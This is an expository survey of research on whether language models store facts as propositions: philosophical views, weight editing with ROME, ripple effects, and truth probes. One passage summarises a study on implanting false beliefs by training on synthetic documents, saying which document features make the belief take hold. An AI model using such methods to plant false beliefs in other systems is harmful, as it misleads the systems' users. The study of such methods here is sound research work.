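Many people doubt that models have beliefs or desires, so Chalmers allows for generalized propositional attitudes, which need not be mental states or fit everyday categories. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. The contents can also be more like maps than sentences, as long as they can match the world or fail to match it. By this standard, the structure in Kim's models of family trees counts. The broader category avoids a dispute about minds, but we can learn little about wording from the fact that a system has generalized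 attitudes, since even a thermostat has them and it uses no words.

Chalmers also separates dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular time. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, so that belief is dispositional. In a neural network, the counterparts of dispositional attitudes would be in the weights and those of occurrent attitudes in the activations.

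A realist could be right that a model represents a proposition when it answers but wrong that it stores the fact as one. Suppose that "The capital of France is" and "The French seat of government is" both produce the same pattern of activations, which then produces "Paris". The model has one occurrent state for both wordings, but it might use a different set of weights to reach that state from each. Altering the activations would then change both answers, while altering one set of weights would change the answer to only one wording.

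### The case for states with truth conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal states with truth conditions, meaning that the states are true or false depending on how the world is. They draw five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that models meet all of them. The states should carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

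Their main example is the network trained on records of Othello games. A probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. After the intervention, the network's next moves changed to fit the altered square. This is evidence against the possibility that the activations recorded only the list of moves and the probe had learned to work out the board from it. The network's moves were suitable even for boards that no legal game can reach. It also did equally well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training data.

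Goldstein and Levinstein cite a test of GPT-3 to show that models can mirror the structure of the world. Researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples that paired names for shades of red with numerical colour codes, and it could then predict codes for blues. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a matching structure doesn't settle what a state represents, because several sets of things can share the same structure.

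The Othello network clearly has states that can misrepresent the board. But the board changes with every move, and the network recomputes it from the moves in its input. Goldstein and Levinstein's hypothesis is about activations, which they distinguish from the knowledge in the weights. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for representations formed while processing an input than for stored facts.

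They also discuss evidence that the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. They suggest that in cases like this, models' representations may be extremely complex and sensitive to context. Here they concede a good deal to the nominalist, because if the state for a fact changed with every context, it couldn't explain why the answer stays the same across wordings.

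Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs, because most theories of belief also require stable dispositions to act. Programs that use language models to write software can carry out long plans, but users set their goals, and each session usually starts with no memory of the last. They think the most serious problem is that a small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain why the answers vary.

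Neither reply helps much with stored facts. The weights are the same in every conversation, so a fact stored there can't belong to one agent and not another. And a user who asks for the capital of Germany is unlikely to be satisfied with a wrong answer such as "Hamburg".

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take to find a belief inside a model. They look for a mechanism that labels a sentence true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. They propose four criteria, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

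Accuracy means that the tags are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, such as settled questions of geography. Coherence means that the tags are logically consistent. If a model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag the negation as false, and "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same tag as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The tags must also extend to combinations of sentences, such as two claims joined by "and". Uniformity means that one method of reading the tags works for every subject, from cities to numbers. Use means that the model uses the tags to generate text.

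No single criterion is enough to show that an internal state represents a proposition. A probe could be highly accurate by detecting which claims are easy to verify online, and the claims that most Westerners believe might be coherent enough to be mistaken for the model's own beliefs.

A family of separate string dispositions could meet some of these criteria. For example, a model might store a separate entry for each sentence it has read, marked true or false. If its sources were reliable, its entries would be accurate. It would also meet the use criterion if each entry affected the model's answers about that sentence. If the sources mostly agreed with one another, so would the entries, and the model could pass the simpler coherence tests.

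Combinations are harder to explain if the model has only separate dispositions. A thousand sentences can form 499,500 pairs joined by "and", and the model would need an entry for each. A general rule for "and" would avoid this, but the model would then have more than separate dispositions. Uniform tags are also hard to explain, because unrelated entries have no obvious reason to store their tags in the same way. A uniform tag that worked on new combinations would therefore be the best evidence for the realist.

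Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because beliefs that took a different form for every subject would be hard to measure. They accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and have beliefs in some sense without a single belief-like representation, and a nominalist can agree with both points.

A truth tag also leaves out what the sentence is about, since "Paris is the capital of France" and "Snow is white" would get the same tag. A model could store each wording of a fact separately and still give them all that tag. To show that it stores one fact, researchers would also need to find a state that different wordings of the Paris sentence share, but that the snow sentence lacks.

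### Is internal evidence too fragile?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to this way of looking for beliefs, in which researchers list the features of beliefs and search the network for a state that has them. They object because other states can have the same features. One example is acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, without believing it. A state of acceptance could guide a model's answers, be fairly coherent, and occur across many topics.

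Philosophers hold that a belief should respond to new evidence and stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference. They argue that probes may also fail to detect fragmentation, since a probe fitted in one context may miss what the model does in another. Probe results can also depend on the researcher's choice of concepts. In the Othello network, they differed greatly when researchers labelled squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

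Friedman and Duede propose combining severe tests of behaviour across many settings with internal methods. Herrmann and Levinstein argue against relying mainly on behaviour. Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to report their real confidence, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a model, which no one can do with a brain.

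Smolin and Wilder's experiments weaken the first half of that reply, because hypothetical bets revealed a fairly consistent degree of belief in the most capable models. The second half is still strong, because behaviour alone can't distinguish one internal state from many dispositions that agree. But Friedman and Duede are right that an intervention is only as informative as the range of behaviour researchers check afterwards. If they alter a state and ask only "What is the capital of France?", they learn only how the change affects the model's response to that string.

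Whether the state is belief or acceptance matters less here, because a model that merely accepts that Paris is the capital of France still has a state with that content. The worry about context is more serious for the realist, since a nominalist would expect to find a state that the model uses for only one kind of question.

### Inference without representation

Inferentialists doubt that researchers should be looking for such states. On the view associated with the philosopher Robert Brandom, a sentence gets its content from its role in reasoning. "Paris is the capital of France" means what it does because it follows from some claims, supports others, such as "France has a capital", and rules out others, such as "Lyon is the capital of France". Inferentialists use these connections to explain what a sentence represents, and the strictest of them do not use representation to explain anything.

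This approach suits language models, whose training text is full of people drawing conclusions from one another's claims. Millière and Buckner discuss a related proposal by Piantadosi and Hill, who argue that models learn the roles that concepts play in relation to one another. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although it refers to nothing that exists. An anti-representationalist can conclude that handling the right inferences is all it takes for a model to have the proposition, whatever its activations look like.

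The account is close to the nominalist reading, but its test is stricter than one might expect. The step from "A is B" to "B is A" is among the simplest inferences, and Berglund's models couldn't make it after training. An inferentialist who judges models by what they do can't reply that the fact is stored but out of reach, because on that view nothing is stored apart from the ability to make the inferences. Brandom's version could avoid this problem, since it concerns the inferences that speakers are committed to, whether or not they draw them, but it would need to explain what commits a model to anything. Millière and Buckner also raise this problem, and ask whether correlations learned from text amount to inferences or only resemble them.

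A realist will also ask why a model's inferences agree with one another. If changing one state changed the model's answers about France's capital however the question was worded, that state would explain the agreement. An anti-representationalist can accept that the state causes the answers but deny that it has to represent anything. Chalmers grants that a purely algorithmic explanation might predict a system's behaviour better, but argues that it would miss generalisations and wouldn't explain why the system acted as it did. The test for error gives his argument some force. If the state read "Lyon" whenever the model answered wrongly, and correcting it fixed the answer, calling the state mistaken would explain many separate failures at once.

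### What each reading predicts

The table below gives the results that each reading would lead us to expect in advance. Neither reading strictly implies its results, because a nominalist can always explain an unexpected result by positing more dispositions, and a realist can blame a failure on recall. Truth probes are the least direct of the four tests, because a model could store facts without tagging them as true.

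| Test | Nominalist reading | Realist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | A model that has learned a fact in one direction will often fail in the other | One state supports both answers, so a failure in one direction should still leave some trace of the fact |
| Rewording | Answers get worse as the wording moves away from the training text, and different wordings depend on different states | Most wordings succeed or fail together, and restoring one state repairs those that fail |
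| Editing | A change affects the edited wording and others much like it | A change carries over to other wordings, other languages and the reverse question |
| Truth probes | A probe fitted to one kind of sentence does poorly on other kinds | One probe works across wordings and subjects, and altering the state it reads changes the model's answers |

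## Where are facts held in the network, and does changing one change all its expressions?

If a model stores a fact as one item, changing that item should change every answer that depends on it. Researchers can test this by editing the weights, but first they need some idea of which weights to edit.

### Keys and values

Language models of the common transformer type have two kinds of component in each layer. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory:

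output = Σ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one position, and each key kᵢ has a value vᵢ. The better a key matches x, the more of its value goes into the output.

Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 pairs in each. They sampled 160 keys and had graduate students read the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key best. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the texts often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

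The researchers also converted each value into a distribution over next tokens. In the upper layers, the value's top token matched the token that followed the key's best-matching text in up to 3.5% of key-value pairs, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

Pairing a pattern in the text with a distribution over next tokens is close to what we would expect from the string description. But a pattern such as "text about television shows" is not a string, and a single pair rarely determined the layer's output. A typical text activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every pair in it.

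A memory of this kind works in one direction. For example, a matrix W with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) links the key (1, 0), for the Space Needle, to the value (0, 1), for Seattle. Multiplying W by the key gives (0, 1), which is Seattle, but multiplying W by the value for Seattle gives (0, 0), which represents nothing. Swapping the rows and columns would make the matrix work from Seattle to the Space Needle, but a network doesn't run its layers backwards. In a real feed-forward layer, the output is also the wrong length to feed back into the second weight matrix, which typically takes in four times as many numbers as it puts out, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Facts that a model holds only in this form would show the reversal curse. Kim's family-tree models didn't show it because they used matrices that score pairs of people,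 which work in both directions.

### From the subject's name to the answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run was normal. In the second they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single internal state from the first run. The state's effect is

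P("Seattle" with noise and the state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring one state in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

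Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the steps of factual recall in more detail in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. One of their prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

1. At the end of the subject's name, the feed-forward layers add many associations to the activations. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off ten early feed-forward layers removed about 88% of such associations, while switching off attention removed less than 30%.
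2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention at the last position picks the right attribute out of the subject's activations. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

In 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, the right word was the top token in at least one attention update to the last position. Before that step, the right word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's activations, so attention selected the answer rather than just passing on the strongest association.

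However, the fact is spread across more than one part of the network. In about 30% of these cases, the weights of an attention component themselves linked the subject to the attribute. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that model families also differ, with GPT-type models relying on early feed-forward layers for facts and Qwen-type models relying more on attention.

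This pathway supports the realist view in one respect. In a left-to-right model, the activations at the end of "Beats Music" can't depend on later words. "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music is a subsidiary of" therefore produce the same state at that point, and the wording matters only afterwards, when attention selects the answer. But this state covers everything the model associates with Beats Music, and it arises only when the text names Beats Music. When asked which companies Apple owns, the model starts from its associations with Apple instead.

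### One map for a whole relation

The selection step could be different for every subject, or one rule could cover a whole relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a very simple rule:

o ≈ βWs + b

The list s holds the activations at the end of the subject's name, and o holds the final activations from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W and the list b are the same for every subject of the relation. The researchers calculated them by measuring how small changes in s affected o in eight examples, such as musicians and their instruments. The constant β corrects for the method's tendency to underestimate those effects.

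They then applied the rule to new subjects and compared its top token with the model's. They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using only facts it got right. For almost half the relations, the tokens matched more than 60% of the time. For others, they rarely matched. For example, GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear rule matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

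Inverting a rule shows how to change a subject's activations to get a different answer. For example, Hernandez and colleagues could calculate a change that should make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Such changes succeeded most often for the relations where the rule best matched the model, so the model appears to use what the rule describes.

The rules can also recover a fact that the model does not state. The researchers wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. The true answer was GPT-J's first choice only 2% of the time and among its top three 41% of the time. When they applied the rule for capitals to the activations at "England", the true answer came first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. So the activations often contained the right city even when the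 model went on to write the wrong one. This supports the view that a model can change its answer without losing the fact, though here the prompt itself encouraged repetition.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same unevenness in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The linear rule matched the model's answers 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. To find out why, they estimated which words the model was likely to produce after the neutral phrase "[subject] is known for", without using the relation. The rule tended to work better for relations where this estimate ranked the model's answers higher, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

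A simple rule may therefore work mainly when the answer is already prominent among the subject's associations. When the model wrote freely about cities, it mentioned the right country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about people, it mentioned the father only 11% of the time. Facts about parents are among those this account explains least well, which is awkward because much of the evidence on reversal concerns them. Rohweder and colleagues also cite work in which the fit changed with the phrasing of the relation, so even a good linear rule may depend on wording.

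### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues went on to change facts in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a memory and inserts a new pair. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take as the key k* the activations that enter W at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different beginnings. They then search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible what it writes after "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

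Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and the edit uses it to protect other facts. For any input x, the edit adds Λ × (u · x) to the layer's output, where u = C⁻¹k*.

In an invented example, the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for a nearby market is (0.6, 0.8). An edit that used k* in place of u would give the market 0.6 of the change, and the model might then place the market in Paris too. Calculating C from these two keys gives u = (1, −0.75). Then u · x is 1 for the Space Needle and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the market, so the model still places the market in Seattle. A real layer receives far more kinds of input, so ROME can keep the interference small but not eliminate it.

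The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. In the table, an edit succeeds on the original wording or a paraphrase if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The last column gives the share of tests on similar subjects in which the old, correct answer was still more probable than the new one. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
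|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The third row is an example of changing a string without changing the fact. The model nearly always gave the new answer to the sentence it had trained on, but preferred it in only about half of the paraphrases. ROME did much better on paraphrases. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine.

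The edits still had less effect on paraphrases. On average, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points in the original wording and by 62.7 in paraphrases. Every paraphrase also kept the subject's exact name, so the edited layer received much the same key each time. ROME's success shows that later layers can use the new value under several wordings of the relation, but not what happens when a question doesn't contain the name.

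The reverse prompt, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", doesn't include "Space Needle", so nothing in it matches the edited key before the model has to answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction and that changing the fact in both directions takes two edits.

### What should follow from an edit

A person who learns that the footballer Lionel Messi has joined a team in Miami will also change her beliefs about which league he plays in and probably about where he lives. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a set of 5,000 edits to test whether language models make such related changes when one fact is edited (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023). They used six tests, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

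| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Name Prince as Nicholas's sibling |
| Composition with the new object | Include Nicholas's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Composition with another subject | Name Nicholas as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Give Nicholas as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
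| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Still name the same mother for Prince |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the targeted fact but did poorly on most of the tests. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to facts about well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. This fits Berglund's finding that models can reverse a fact they have just read but not one they learned in training.

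Some of these tests bear on the dispute more than others. "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" name the same man, so a model with one stored fact about him should pass the aliasing test. Naming Prince as Nicholas's sibling is a reverse question, which we would expect a directional memory to fail. But Messi's home and the professions of Prince's siblings are further facts. Someone can correct one entry in an atlas without correcting the entries that follow from it, and each entry is still a stored fact. Failures to update further facts count against the idea that models believe what follows from their beliefs, and much less against the idea that they store propositions.

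Logical generalisation was still the most challenging category according to *ChainEdit* (2025), which tried to spread edits along chains of explicit logical rules. The need for such rules suggests that editing a fact in the weights doesn't by itself update the facts that follow from it.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied Cohen's tests to 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. The diffusion models scored within or above the range of two left-to-right models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But the tests covered only the edits that had succeeded, which ranged from 18 to 99 of the 100 depending on the model and method, so the scores come from different sets of facts and are hard to compare. They don't overturn Guo's finding that an edit to a diffusion model hardly affects the answer to the reverse question.

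Changes can also spread to knowledge they were not meant to affect. In *RippleBench* (2025), Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues tested eight methods for removing dangerous knowledge of biology from a model. All eight also lowered its accuracy on nearby topics, and the loss shrank as the topics became more distant in meaning. The pattern was almost the same in four models, so it probably depends more on the method than on the model. Removing a whole subject is a cruder change than replacing one fact, but compared with Cohen's results, this suggests that changes to the weights spread more readily to topics that resemble the target than to statements that follow from it.

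### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layers to edit, and took the edits' success as confirmation that those layers store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several layers. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact.

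Tracing where a fact is stored did not help predict which edits would succeed. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked well on average at every layer tested except the last, even for facts that tracing had located in a different layer.

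Nearly all the edits outside the last layer succeeded, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report similar results with other models, editing methods and measures of success, and the main point, that an edit at one layer can override a fact that doesn't seem to be stored there, doesn't depend on the correlation.

Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the model's answer. So a large enough push towards "Paris" in layer 6 could outweigh a push towards "Seattle" from layer 17 without erasing the original memory.

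Editing is a weaker test than it first appears, for both sides, because an edit may cover up the original fact instead of replacing it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the researcher found the stored fact. If the edit fails to change the answer to the reverse question, the model didn't necessarily store two facts, since it may still be using the original to answer that question. The fairest test would remove the old fact before adding the new one, and check that the old answer had gone in every wording.

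*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes the more specific "knowledge neuron" thesis that keys and values in the feed-forward layers store facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. The paper treats this as an ambitious step beyond the original evidence, which was that keys respond to patterns, such as phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and that their values change the probabilities of the next token.

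A weight that makes "Ottawa" more probable after "Canada's capital is" might hold only an association between words. To count as knowledge, it should also make "Ottawa" more probable in other wordings where it is the right answer. In Meng's figures, editing by knowledge neurons falls short of this standard, since it barely changed the answer even in the original wording. ROME does better, but only for wordings that start from the same name.

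### Facts implanted by training

Developers can also implant a false claim without editing chosen weights, by training a model on synthetic documents that another model writes as if the claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models believe facts implanted this way. A deep belief would affect the model's output on related subjects and would persist when a user challenged it.

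One set of experiments examined what makes the training work. The researchers began with poor documents, which contradicted the invented background story, mentioned the false fact only vaguely, and contained giveaways such as an unfilled "[Name Here]". They then had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story and stating the fact directly both helped a great deal, while making them more realistic helped much less.

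The model learned the claims about equally well whether the researchers attributed them to well-known people and institutions, attributed them to believable fictional ones, or removed all signs of authority. A reader who weighed testimony would be more cautious about an anonymous claim. The model seems to take in whatever its training text states often and clearly, whoever states it. This fits the description of the model as an atlas better than as a believer, and it also would not surprise a defender of the string description.

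The finding that consistency matters is more interesting, because the documents differ in wording. If the model kept a separate entry for each string, documents that agreed about the world but shared few phrases would do little to reinforce one another. The result suggests that these documents train something in common. It isn't conclusive, because contradictory documents also put competing words after similar phrases, which would weaken learning even in a model that stored only strings.

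Training on documents is also a poor test of whether a model stores a fact once, because a varied set of documents will often state the fact in both orders. Berglund's experiments avoided this by stating each test fact in only one order. Challenges from users also reveal little about storage, since Sokol's models changed their answers under pressure even about the shape of the Earth.

### Shared concepts and shared facts across languages

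Translation is the strictest test for a stored fact, and none of Cohen's six tests includes it. The aliasing test comes closest, because "Germany" and "Deutschland" are two names for one country, much as "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" are two names for one man.

Models seem to have internal states that aren't tied to any particular wording. The Golden Gate Bridge unit in Claude responded to pictures as well as text, and the experiments that Futrell and Mahowald cite found grammatical structure that carries over between languages. But having one concept of Germany, one of Berlin and one of a capital city doesn't necessarily mean that a model has one stored fact about them.

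Whether changing a fact in one language also changes it in another depends on where in the network the two languages' activations become alike. Suppose a model looks up a country's capital in layer 10. If "Germany" and "Deutschland" already produce the same activations by layer 5, the lookup receives the same input in both cases and has to return the same result, so the two languages share the stored fact as well as the concept. If the activations become alike only in layer 20, the model looks up the capital separately for each language, using different keys, and only the results merge. In either case, a researcher who examined layer 25 would find the same concepts active in both languages.

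Concepts shared between languages therefore amount to a shared fact only if the network forms them before it looks the fact up. This is hard to do if Geva and colleagues are right that much of the lookup happens in the early layers, where the network has had little chance to convert the name into a representation common to both languages.

ROME's formula suggests a direct way to test whether an edit keyed to "Germany" also reaches "Deutschland". The share of the change that reaches any other input x is (u · x) / (u · k*), which resembles Guo's measurement for reverse questions. A share near 1 for "Deutschland" would mean that the edited layer treats the two names as the same key, and a share near 0 would mean that the German name has a separate entry there. Researchers would still have to ask the model the question in German, because attention in the later layers might hold its own copy of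 the answer.

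## Does a model mark statements as true independently of their wording?

Model editing tests one fact at a time. Researchers can also look for a pattern in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones, whatever the sentences are about. A realist would expect one such pattern to work for all kinds of sentences, while a nominalist would expect a pattern found in one kind to fail often on others.

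### Training a truth probe

Researchers start with sentences they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". They run each one through the model and record the activations in one layer at the last token, usually the full stop, because attention at that position can draw on the whole sentence. A linear probe, in the form that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, turns these activations into a probability that the sentence is true:

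P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − μ)))

Here h is the list of activations for one sentence, and μ is the average of h over the training sentences. Training finds the weights w that best separate true sentences from false ones. These weights are called the truth direction because moving the activations along w raises the probe's score. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for true sentences minus the average for false ones.

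The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe has thousands of weights, so it might create a pattern that the model didn't learn in training. To check this, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and fitted four kinds of probe to sentences about animals. The probes' AUCs on new sentences were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0.

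To test whether the model uses this information, researchers add a multiple of w to the activations for a false sentence and check whether the model then treats the sentence as true. They can also subtract it from the activations for a true sentence. If the model's answers change as predicted, and adding a random vector of the same size has little effect, the model probably uses something encoded along w.

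Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, combined these methods on sets of simple statements. They reported a linear truth direction that generalized to other topics and sentence structures, and supported this finding with causal interventions. Their probes still lost accuracy on unfamiliar sets of sentences, but did better when the training sentences included negations.

### The word "not"

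In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that two earlier methods, including a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Adding "not" to the sentences reduced that probe's accuracy by roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models had beliefs.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failure with two directions instead of one. A general direction points from false to true in all sentences, while a polarity-sensitive direction does so in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. They found that two dimensions were still enough when they added German sentences and sentences with "and" or "or".

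In simple sentences about cities, the polarity-sensitive direction matches whether the sentence pairs the city with the right country. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both do, though only the first is true. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate this pairing from truth, because the two always agree in those sentences.

The probe's scores for negated sentences then depend on which signal is stronger. Suppose for simplicity that each sentence has only two activations. One is positive if the sentence is true and negative if it is false. The other is positive if the city and country belong together and negative if they don't. The table gives the scores of a probe trained on the two affirmative sentences by subtracting averages. A positive score means "true". The stronger signal has size 2 and the weaker one has size 1.

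| Sentence | Pairing stronger | Equal | Truth stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Paris is not in France | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Paris is not in Japan | −6 | 0 | 6 |

The probe labels the affirmative sentences correctly in every column. It labels all the negated sentences incorrectly when the pairing signal is stronger, cannot classify them when the two signals are equal, and labels them all correctly when the truth signal is stronger.

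Poulis and colleagues found much the same sequence inside a single model. They trained a probe on affirmative sentences about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. The probes in the middle layers distinguished true negated sentences from false ones well.

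At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. After that, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

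This explains most of the dispute about negation. The early layers encode an association between two names, which is roughly what we would expect from the string description. By the middle layers, the network has combined that association with the "not", which it must do to represent a proposition rather than its opposite.

Whether probes generalize to negations also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. If any AUC above 0.5 counts as a success, which is a low bar, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann's negative result came from the weaker models of the time, not the probes. However, they examined Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13,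 close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. The probes may have failed on two topics in that model only because these layers were slightly too early.

### Typos, odd word order and translation

All of these tests apply a probe trained on one kind of sentence to another kind. If the probe fails, the model may still separate true from false in the new sentences, but along a different direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a new probe on each altered version of the text. They tested ten models from four families on four sets of statements and questions.

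They altered the text by adding typos, inserting stray punctuation, negating sentences, translating them into French and Spanish by machine, and reordering them in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). To measure how unlike the training data each version was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln P(token | earlier tokens))

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10 on that text. For one family of models with public training data, perplexity was higher on text whose six-word sequences were rarer in that data.

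On the simplest set, all three of their methods started with an AUC of 0.96 or more for Llama 3.1 8B. Two were probes on the activations. The third compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers when asked whether the statement was correct. All three did worse as perplexity rose, and so did probes on the other sets, where the starting AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The table shows how the alterations affected a non-linear probe on the simplest set.

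| Change to the text | Perplexity | Separation of true from false |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, punctuation, Yoda's word order | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
| Negation | About the same | About the same |
| French or Spanish | About the same | Falls more sharply |

Haller and colleagues conclude that models have shallow knowledge tied to the exact phrasing of their training text. They add that separation fell at least as steeply on the questions a model had answered correctly in their original wording.

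But odd text could make a sentence harder to read without changing the stored fact. A person who knows the capital of France may still stumble over a sentence with a stray symbol after every fifth character. The result for correctly answered questions fits this explanation equally well, since the model must have had most of those facts.

Haller's own figures partly support the reply. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope relating AUC to perplexity on the simplest set was −1.53 for the non-linear probe but only −0.37 when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was correct. The model could evidently still judge many altered statements that the probe could no longer separate. The same contrast appears on the other three sets. It doesn't hold for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers got worse faster than the probe did on the simplest set.

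The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Haller and colleagues tried six layers in most models, picked the best one using the original text, and kept it for every altered version. If a model needs more layers to process a garbled sentence, it might mark the sentence as true in a later layer that they didn't check.

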